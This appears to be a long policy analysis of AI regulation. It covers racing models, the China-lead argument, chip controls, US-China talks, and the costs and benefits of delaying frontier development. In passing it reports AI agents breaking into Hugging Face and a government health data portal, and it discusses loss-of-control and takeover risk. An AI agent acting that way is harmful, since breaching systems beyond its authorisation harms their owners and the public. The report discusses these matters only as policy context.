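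Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives the best theoretical case for voluntary pacing. In Gan's model, pledges fail partly because developers choose one constant speed and cannot punish a rival that breaks its pledge. In the intermediate range, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep a shared pace without government involvement, because each knows the other would start racing again if it sped up. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose more than it gained by waiting for safety to catch up.

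### When regulation makes things worse

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a conclusion more favourable to light-touch regulation. In its model, developers either take precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them works s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

When the race is short and the prize is large, developers as a group do better with precautions if p is greater than 1 − 1/s, but they take precautions voluntarily only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes work 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

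| Risk of a setback | What developers do | What is best for them as a group | Effect of enforcing precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skipping precautions | Lower welfare |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Taking precautions | Higher welfare |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Taking precautions | None |

At a risk of 20 per cent, for example, developers that skip precautions earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as careful ones in the same period. Requiring all developers to take precautions would then cut their earnings by a sixth. At 50 per cent, those that skip precautions earn 0.75 times as much as careful ones, so requiring precautions would help. Adding developers widens the range in which regulation helps, as in Gan's model. If the prize is far off and income along the way matters more, developers may be too cautious.

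A regulator would need to know the risk to apply this, and it usually doesn't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to commit to safety precautions. If two developers agree to take precautions and one breaks the agreement, a penalty slows that developer's work. Developers who refuse to sign can skip precautions without punishment.

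In simulations, most developers stayed out of agreements and worked fast when the risk was low. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy was to sign, comply and punish signatories that cheated. This worked because signatories also skipped precautions when a rival refused to sign, so the rival gained nothing by refusing. Penalties for breaking agreements produced better results than penalties for all risky behaviour, whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed them. When the penalties were weak, some developers signed and cheated.

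This result offers only qualified support for self-regulation. The agreements in the model are voluntary to enter but binding afterwards, and neither the White House accord nor the companies' own pledges carry a comparable penalty for breaking them. California's SB 53 comes closer because it includes fines for developers that break their published frameworks. The mechanism also depends on developers knowing the risk and bearing it themselves. If the public bears most of it, a developer may refuse to sign even when the danger is large.

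### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The two groups of models differ most in how much finishing early is worth. In Gan's model, each month of delay reduces the final value by 0.25 per cent, so taking 69 months instead of 18 reduces it by only about 12 per cent. In Han and colleagues' model, earnings are measured per unit of time, so finishing twice as fast doubles them.

This difference can change the conclusion. In Gan's model, competing developers have a 25 per cent chance of surviving and finish in 18 months, while developers under a common rule have a 94 per cent chance and finish in 69 months. Han and colleagues' method implies dividing the chance of survival by the time taken, which gives about 1.4 per cent a month in both cases, so the race looks as good as the rule. With Gan's discounting, the rule is more than three times better.

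Counting earnings per month makes sense when a developer can start again after a failure, such as an ordinary faulty product, but makes little sense for a catastrophe that ends the whole industry. Han and colleagues' warning therefore applies best to rules for everyday AI products, and Gan's result to rules for catastrophic risk.

The models also differ in how risk depends on speed. In Gan's model, developers become safer by waiting because safety research continues in the meantime. If they learned nothing while waiting, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous AI models, and Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow them. In Han and colleagues' model, risk depends on how often a developer skips precautions, and time alone does not reduce it, so a rule that only delayed work would bring no benefit. These results are a good reason to judge a proposed delay by what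 researchers could learn during it.

The case for requiring precautions is also stronger when they slow development less. In Gan's model, developers can divert computing power from customers to safety, so safety work hardly slows research until it becomes very large. Han and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a developer down. In their model, if skipping a precaution such as OpenAI's new monitoring made development 20 per cent faster, enforcing it would lower welfare only at risks below about 17 per cent. If skipping it made development only 10 per cent faster, that threshold would fall to 9 per cent.

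The models agree more that a smaller prize makes developers more careful. When Gan halves the prize's share of the industry's value and leaves the rest unchanged, competing developers cut research from 50 to about 8 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. Developers in Han and colleagues' model also become careful once ordinary income outweighs the prize. A larger prize strengthens the case for a common rule, except where the risk is so low that speed does little harm.

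None of these calculations fully includes the public's interests. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' combined value, which leaves out benefits to customers and the deaths of people with no stake in the companies. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk can be justified in most of his scenarios, even when future generations are given no weight. This suggests the omitted losses are large, but faster medical progress could also be worth a great deal.

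Governments have to decide before they know which assumptions hold. Han and colleagues treat this ignorance as a reason to avoid blanket rules. The economist Joshua Gans similarly finds that liability after harm works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about the risks over time. They find that ignorance is instead a reason to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress makes slower adoption better, because each early use could do more damage.

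Acemoglu and Lensman also find that applying the same rule to all sectors helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz, as quoted by MIT News, they tentatively prefer a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. Their model is about how quickly businesses adopt a technology, so it supports delaying some releases more directly than it supports delaying research. Waiting to learn also works only if early mistakes are small enough to survive.

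## Whether US regulation would hand the lead to China

A rule stops developers from racing each other only if it binds all of them, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Opponents of strong regulation argue that it would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. The world would then face the same dangers slightly later, from models that Americans had less influence over.

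Senior officials and companies have argued for years that US regulation would hand the lead to China. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes all three. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November 2026 that "we must stay ahead", because Chinese models are dangerous and American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against them, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). President Trump said "whoever wins SI wins." The title of Leavy's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applies the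 argument to Dario Amodei's proposals.

The argument that regulation would hand China the lead can hold even if safety rules work. Suppose a law made every American model safer but let a Chinese developer reach a dangerous capability first. The law would not cover the model that mattered most, and countries that bought Chinese models would have less reason to follow American standards. How likely this is depends on the size of the American lead, what sustains it, and whether Chinese developers would keep up their pace.

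### How large the lead is

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it covers released models and the skills that benchmarks test. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its December 2025 report on frontier trends, cited estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models were Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the Chinese lag, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

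More recently, in November 2026, Amodei estimated that the US lead over China was at most 6 to 12 months in most cases. He has seen unreleased models, but he also wants Congress to tighten chip controls, and a narrow lead helps his case. Bessent said the United States was obviously ahead but gave no number.

All three figures could understate the American lead in the most advanced work. American companies keep some of their best models internal for months, and a Chinese model trained to do well on public benchmarks may look closer to the frontier than it is. The figures could overstate the lead in other respects, since they do not measure how quickly factories, armies or hospitals adopt AI.

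A voluntary pause by one company need not shorten the US lead over China. While Anthropic was postponing its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it, so only a rule that binds every American developer would put the lead at risk.

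### How much of the lead rests on chips

The United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China, which Chinese developers have described as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". Talent and capital matter too, and it is hard to say how much of the seven-month gap each factor explains. But if China's chips are years behind and its models only months behind, its developers must be making up much of the difference with efficient methods and with imported, smuggled or rented chips.

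US policy on chip exports to China has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few chips because China wants to build its own.

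An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s running at 40 per cent of that speed, they would take about 19 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Sales on this scale could plausibly have shortened the American lead by more than a yearly audit would. An official who opposes safety rules because of China should therefore worry at least as much about chip sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but their limited orders make this less convincing.

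Policy has since become stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the best chips or using them remotely. Its supporters want to attach it to the year-end defence bill, and the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions. Amodei publicly backed three such bills on the day he asked for a limit on the pace of AI development in the US, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

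If tighter chip controls lengthened the US lead over China by three months, a domestic rule that slowed American developers by three months would leave the lead unchanged. Combining the two has a timing problem, because a domestic rule slows American developers at once, while chip controls take effect gradually as Chinese data centres fall behind. The controls also give China a stronger reason to replace American chips altogether.

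### Whether Chinese developers would slow down too

If Chinese developers mostly copied American ones, an American slowdown would also slow China. There is good evidence that they do some copying. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way. Developers can also copy through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

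That figure does not measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting its rivals as imitators. DeepSeek has also published its own efficient training methods. Chinese developers would probably advance more slowly without American models to learn from, but they would not stop.

Any reliance by Chinese developers on copying American work would also protect the US lead less during a short delay than during a long one. Even if American companies released nothing new, a developer seven months behind could keep up its pace for most of seven months by learning from existing American work, slowing down only as it caught up.

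Delaying only the release of American models could lengthen the American lead in capability. It would hardly slow American research, but it would hold back Chinese developers, who can distil only models they can access. In the meantime, American companies might lose foreign customers to Chinese models.

### The rules that China imposes on its own developers

China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 sets specific tests for these aims across 31 categories of risk. In October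 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

China requires an assessment before launch, while the US federal review is voluntary. Chinese companies have still come within months of the American frontier, which is some evidence that a compulsory check at release need not stop a country from competing. Nobody knows how much closer they would be without the check.

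China's binding AI rules mainly concern content and ordinary security. Its AI Safety Governance Framework names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks, but it is only guidance. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to test models before release, and five more signed an updated version of the pledge in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and make developers keep safety frameworks, both of which would be new requirements.

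China therefore regulates the release of AI models but leaves their development mostly unregulated. The rules that Zhang and colleagues describe would do little to slow a Chinese company that used a model internally to build the next one.

Chinese experts seem unlikely to support such a limit soon. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's November essay, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development came before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred rules like those in civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. China might therefore adopt its own version of an American law on incidents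 and testing, but probably not of a waiting period.

### The reply in "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the China argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its goal of national security but questions whether deregulation would achieve it. He rejects three assumptions behind the argument: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the resulting lead makes the country safer.

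Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that disappears within months. But these figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which used a leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. Two models can get similar votes even when one is much better at difficult tasks. Later estimates that Chinese models lag by six to twelve months also suggest that the gap did not keep closing.

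His reasoning has a deeper problem, because a country can hold a lasting lead even if each advantage is brief, as long as it keeps producing new ones. If China matches every American model seven months later, the United States is always seven months ahead. That lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would make more progress in those seven months.

His second claim is that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Evidence from medical devices suggests that strict approval rules hinder innovation, because patents and new products rose sharply when the FDA relaxed them. Abiri's claim is plausible for disclosure and audits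 but doubtful for licensing.

His third claim is the most persuasive. He argues that without safeguards, the race would spread tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and would eventually produce systems that nobody can control. The events of 2026 support part of this. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, although Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. American rules could reduce such dangers whatever China does.

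Proponents of the China argument have a good answer on deliberate misuse. If capabilities spread as quickly as Abiri thinks, a safeguard on an American model keeps a dangerous ability from criminals only until a less protected Chinese model has it too. On the estimates above, that might take four to eight months. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair software, as Project Glasswing was meant to help them do.

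Others doubt how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This second point is hard to answer for anyone who takes loss of control seriously, but weaker against those who think AI will remain a powerful but controllable tool and see a Chinese lead as the larger danger.

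### Moving abroad and downloading open models

An American company could not escape a law by moving abroad if the law covered every company selling in the United States, as SB 1047 would have done for California. The company would also have to give up its American customers. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

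AI companies can move training abroad more easily than sales. If a rule covered only training runs in the United States, a developer could rent a data centre in the Gulf and bring the finished model back. Congress could prevent this by applying the rule to the company wherever it trains its models, or to any model used or sold in the United States. The US government also has some control over foreign data centres because they need American chips. Individual researchers could still leave for less regulated countries, but few places could offer them as much computing power as the leading American companies.

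Open-weight models are a more serious gap. Anyone can download a Chinese one and run it without either government's permission, so an American release rule cannot keep that model's abilities from an American criminal. If the rule made American developers stop publishing weights, start-ups that wanted a model they could run and modify themselves would have fewer American ones to choose from and might use Chinese ones instead. This supports exempting weaker open models from strict duties, but not the strongest ones, because Chinese developers could use the published weights the same day.

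### Delays of one, three and twelve months

The table shows what the American lead would be after a one-off delay, if the delay affected every American developer and China kept up its pace. It subtracts the delay from three estimates of the lead, which are, in order, Epoch's smallest gap, Epoch's average gap and the top of Amodei's range.

| American delay | Starting lead of 4 months | Starting lead of 7 months | Starting lead of 12 months |
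|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 11 months ahead |
| 3 months | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| 12 months | 8 months behind | 5 months behind | Level |

A one-month delay would use up between a twelfth and a quarter of the lead, which is less than the gap has varied since 2023. A three-month delay would leave the United States ahead in every case, though only narrowly in the first case. A one-year delay would erase even the largest of these leads. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against mild rules but a strong one against a unilateral one-year pause. A year is near the lower end of the extra time Amodei would like the world to have.

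Accounting for imitation would change the last result only slightly. Suppose a third of China's progress depends on having better American models to learn from. Chinese developers, starting seven months behind, would catch up in seven months and then advance at two-thirds of their former speed for the remaining five months. They would finish about 3.3 months ahead instead of five.

Repeated delays are a more serious concern than a single delay. A rule that delayed each generation of models by a month would, at two generations a year, use up a seven-month lead in three and a half years. Over that period, chip controls or a Chinese decision to adopt similar rules could affect the lead more than the exact length of each delay.

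### The talks that began in September 2026

The argument that US regulation would hand the lead to China would lose most of its force if China adopted a matching rule, so talks between the two governments matter. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ little except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence".

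The channel would be useful only if each government knew what had happened in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. Zhang and colleagues write that China already requires incident reporting. The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier developers, so the reporting clause in the FRONTIER Act would help American diplomacy as well as domestic safety.

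Before the November round, people involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that they wanted to define what counts as a major AI risk, settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), goes further and proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

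None of these proposals would limit the speed of development. A shared testing standard could still weaken the argument that regulation would hand China the lead, because American developers would no longer be the only ones who had to test. A joint limit on training or on AI research by AI would be much harder to agree on, since each government would have to verify what happens inside the other's data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He said China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up.

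Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". On the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two sides had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced results by early December.

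## How many months a rule would cost, and when the delay is worth it

Delays of one, three and twelve months would have very different effects on the American lead over China, so it matters how long a delay each rule would cause. Three questions are enough for a rough estimate:

1. Does the rule restrict training and internal deployment, or only release? If it restricts only release, the development delay is close to zero.
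2. Does it hold up work that has to happen in sequence? If a developer would have tested a model for 21 days anyway, and officials can test it at the same time, a 30-day review adds only nine days.
3. Does the delay happen once, or does the rule slow all later work? A one-off delay stays the same length, while a proportional one keeps growing.

The table applies these questions to five rules, assuming that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, roughly the recent rate. It also assumes that a review delays release by its full length while research continues, and that a halt stops all research.

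| Rule | Development delay | Index points held back |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review before each release | About zero | 1.2, in released models only |
| 90-day review before each release | About zero | 3.7, in released models only |
| Two-week halt to all research | Two weeks | 0.6 |
| One-year halt to all research | 12 months | 15 |
| All research 10% slower | 4 months for every 36 months of normal progress | 1.5 after one year, 4.5 after three |

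To find how many points a one-off delay holds back, multiply the yearly rate by the length of the delay in years. At 15 points a year, a 30-day delay holds back 15 × 30/365 ≈ 1.2 points. For a proportional slowdown, divide the original duration by the remaining speed. At 90% speed, 36 months of progress takes 36/0.9 = 40 months.

The reviews do not slow later growth, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer testing before release as "pacing". A 10 per cent slowdown causes a longer delay than a 90-day halt once developers have made more than 27 months of normal progress, because progress that normally takes 27 months would take 30 (27/0.9 = 30).

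The number of points a review would hold back depends on how fast AI is improving. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR study of Anthropic that estimated recent progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice that rate, a 30-day review would hold back 2.5 points and a 90-day review would hold back 7.4. The public would wait just as long as at the slower rate but would be further behind in capability.

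### Why a halt can cost less than its length

A halt delays development by its full length only if no useful work continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research goes on, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. OpenAI's two-week pause in August also covered only part of its training, so the two weeks in the table are an upper limit on the delay it caused.

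Developers also keep receiving new chips during a halt. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his model of competing developers, Gan (2026) again assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so growth in computing power alone doubles it every twelve months. The total research capacity a developer has accumulated by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed, a developer reaches the end of the model's dangerous period in 18 months, when this total is 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83.

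If the developer stops all research for the first 12 months while its stock of chips grows, it finishes when 2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83, or after about 23.2 months, a delay of only 5.2 months. A two-week halt at the start delays the finish by about five days. Either halt would delay the finish by its full length if it came just before the end, because the developer would have no time to catch up.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a catch-up would occur only if the government lifted the restriction suddenly or developers evaded it, and if progress could return largely to where it would have been. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof therefore prefers limits on computing power that rise gradually, or a tax the government can adjust. He also warns that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most useful. A pause that came too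 early would stop progress when efforts to reduce the danger achieve relatively little, and it might leave no extra time, or even less, for the critical period later.

A rule can restrict computing power without stopping research. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of its chips used for capability research takes 22.1 months instead of 18. Research speed in the model scales with the square root of the number of chips used, so taking away 10 per cent of them slows research by only about 5 per cent at any given stage.

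Slowing the growth of computing power has a larger effect over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if growth in computing power halves, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete also halves. If this length doubles every four months, AI would take 17 months to progress from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a working month, about 20 times as long. At half the growth rate, it would take 35 months. The estimate assumes that improving algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. If AI could improve its own software without many more chips, the rule would delay progress less.

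### Forecasts that depend on policy

The most specific forecasts of a rule's effect concern Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model to help build the next one. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled two milestones, the first when AI fully automates AI research and the second when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of research by about two months and the later milestone by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout. The delay to the later milestone can be longer than the waiting period because developers have to wait again with each new model.

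These figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid some of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

Many forecasts of AI progress, including the 18-month scenario behind Gan's models, assume that no such rule exists. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi would be surprised if AI had not come close to automating AI research by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down", and adds that collective action would lengthen such timelines. Because these forecasts assume no regulation, they cannot show that regulation would be useless. If a law passed and AI then arrived later than forecast, that would not make the forecast wrong.

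According to the same post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and he wants a pause. If he is right, even a good law may come too late. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would not require the largest developers to hire a verifier until about eighteen months after enactment.

Forecasts of how much safer a delay would make AI are vaguer. In its example, the AI Futures Project estimates that requiring developers to make a convincing case for safety before going further would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75 per cent to 40 per cent. Amodei writes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk but gives no number.

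Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly researchers can make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" without stopping development. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The United States does not have that long a lead, so he wants to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If Lifland is right, a 90-day waiting period is useful mainly as a first step.

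### How much computing power a safety rule would take

Governments can also make AI safer by requiring more safety research, with or without a delay. In Gan's allocation model, a single developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, the shares are the same as in his model of competing developers.

A regulator then tries to lower the chance of catastrophe as far as possible. It may take away at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the service customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Each rule in the table stays within this limit.

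| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| Customers give up computing power | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 57.7% |
| Capability research gives it up | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.17 months | 54.8% |
| Customers give it up, mostly early | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | None | 51.0% |

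Most of the reduction in risk requires no delay. Moving about 10 per cent of the developer's computing power from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points without delaying any capability. Taking that computing power from capability research instead lowers the chance by another 2.9 points. Doing the safety research early helps more than either choice, because its findings reduce all later risk.

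Tripling the safety share does not triple the learning. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, since developers also learn by studying models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A share of 14.8 per cent therefore speeds learning up by only about 36 per cent:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8/5) ≈ 1.36

Extra computing power for safety work can come from customers or from capability research. The better source depends on whether customers could use the researchers' chips as soon as the dangerous period ends. If they could, slowing research would make them wait longer for a large improvement in service, so they would lose less by giving up some computing power now. If they couldn't, they would lose less from slower research.

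The answer also depends on how much computing power research already uses. Gan finds that if the share is above 64 per cent, capability research should give up the power in either case. Anthropic's stock-market registration statement implies that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability research to gain more safety. But the 73 per cent includes spending on free users and on Anthropic's own use of its models, so research's share could be below 64 per cent.

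Giving up more service brings a longer delay. If the regulator could take away 69 per cent of service and customers could not use any freed chips, the best rule with constant shares would delay the end of the period by 5.5 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 20 per cent.

The initial risk affects how much a rule helps more than it affects which rule to choose. The early safety programme lowers a full-speed risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent, and one of 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, removing about half of the risk in each case.

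The model omits several things that could change these results. It has only one developer, and it represents the risk of being overtaken only by an assumed 12-month limit on any delay. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts in every field. In a test where the danger continued, the chance of catastrophe under a constant safety rule was 99 per cent, so the result depends heavily on that assumption, which nobody can check.

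The shares are still useful to compare with current practice. Gan reports that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The White House accord doesn't set a share.

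### The cost of postponed benefits

A delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because governments may regulate badly. They want any rule to target only research that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI.

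*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) calculates how much danger people should accept in return for growth. The answer depends mainly on how much extra well-being people get from becoming much richer. Under log utility, a standard assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If people have a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

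SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* describes Jones's best-known example, in which AI makes people 50 times richer over 40 years but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^40, or about one in three, and people with log utility (a risk aversion of 1) would accept it. Jones finds that people with a risk aversion of 2 or more should be much more cautious. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts people's measured risk aversion at about 1.5, between the two cases.

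Jones's example compares having AI with not having it. Most rules would only make people wait, which costs much less.

### A break-even calculation

The calculation below borrows Jones's fiftyfold growth and asks how far a delay must lower the chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile. It assumes that:

- if nothing goes wrong, AI makes everyone 50 times richer over 40 years, with growth of about 10 per cent a year;
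- during a delay, living standards stay at today's level;
- a catastrophe would kill everyone near the start, and its chance without a delay is 10 per cent;
- a year of life at today's living standard is worth six times a year's consumption;
- only the next 40 years count, and later years count as much as earlier ones.

Let P be the chance of catastrophe without a delay, W the total well-being over the 40 years if AI goes well, and L the part of W that people lose by waiting. The delay breaks even when the chance of catastrophe falls by

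(1 − P) × L / (W − L)

With log utility, W is 318 times a year's consumption today, and a one-year delay lowers that multiple by 3.9, to about 314. To make up for this loss, the delay must reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 × 3.9/314, or about 1.1 percentage points, from 10 to 8.9 per cent.

| Delay | Fall in risk needed with log utility | Fall in risk needed with a risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
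| 1 month | 0.09 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 years | 5.5 | 1.7 |

With the measured risk aversion of 1.5, a one-year delay needs a fall of about 0.5 points.

These figures leave out people who die while waiting for new medicines. About 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would mean that 0.4 per cent of the population died who could have been saved. If each death counts equally, the delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points more to be worthwhile. That is probably too high, because most people who die are old and would lose fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe. But the figure would be higher if AI also greatly lengthened life. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025),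 Jones finds that explosive growth is worth the existential risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer.

Gan's results give a rough idea of whether a delay could pass this test. In his table, the 1.17-month delay lowers the risk by 2.9 percentage points more than the constant rule without a delay. His model scales the danger in proportion, so if the full-speed risk were 5 per cent, the same delay would lower it by about 0.23 points. With the postponed medicines included, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.16 points under log utility, or 0.07 with a risk aversion of 2. A reduction of 0.23 points would exceed both thresholds.

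On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction at full speed is above about 3 per cent under log utility, or about 1.6 per cent with a risk aversion of 2. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand can therefore reasonably oppose even a short delay, while someone who puts it at one in ten should accept one if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

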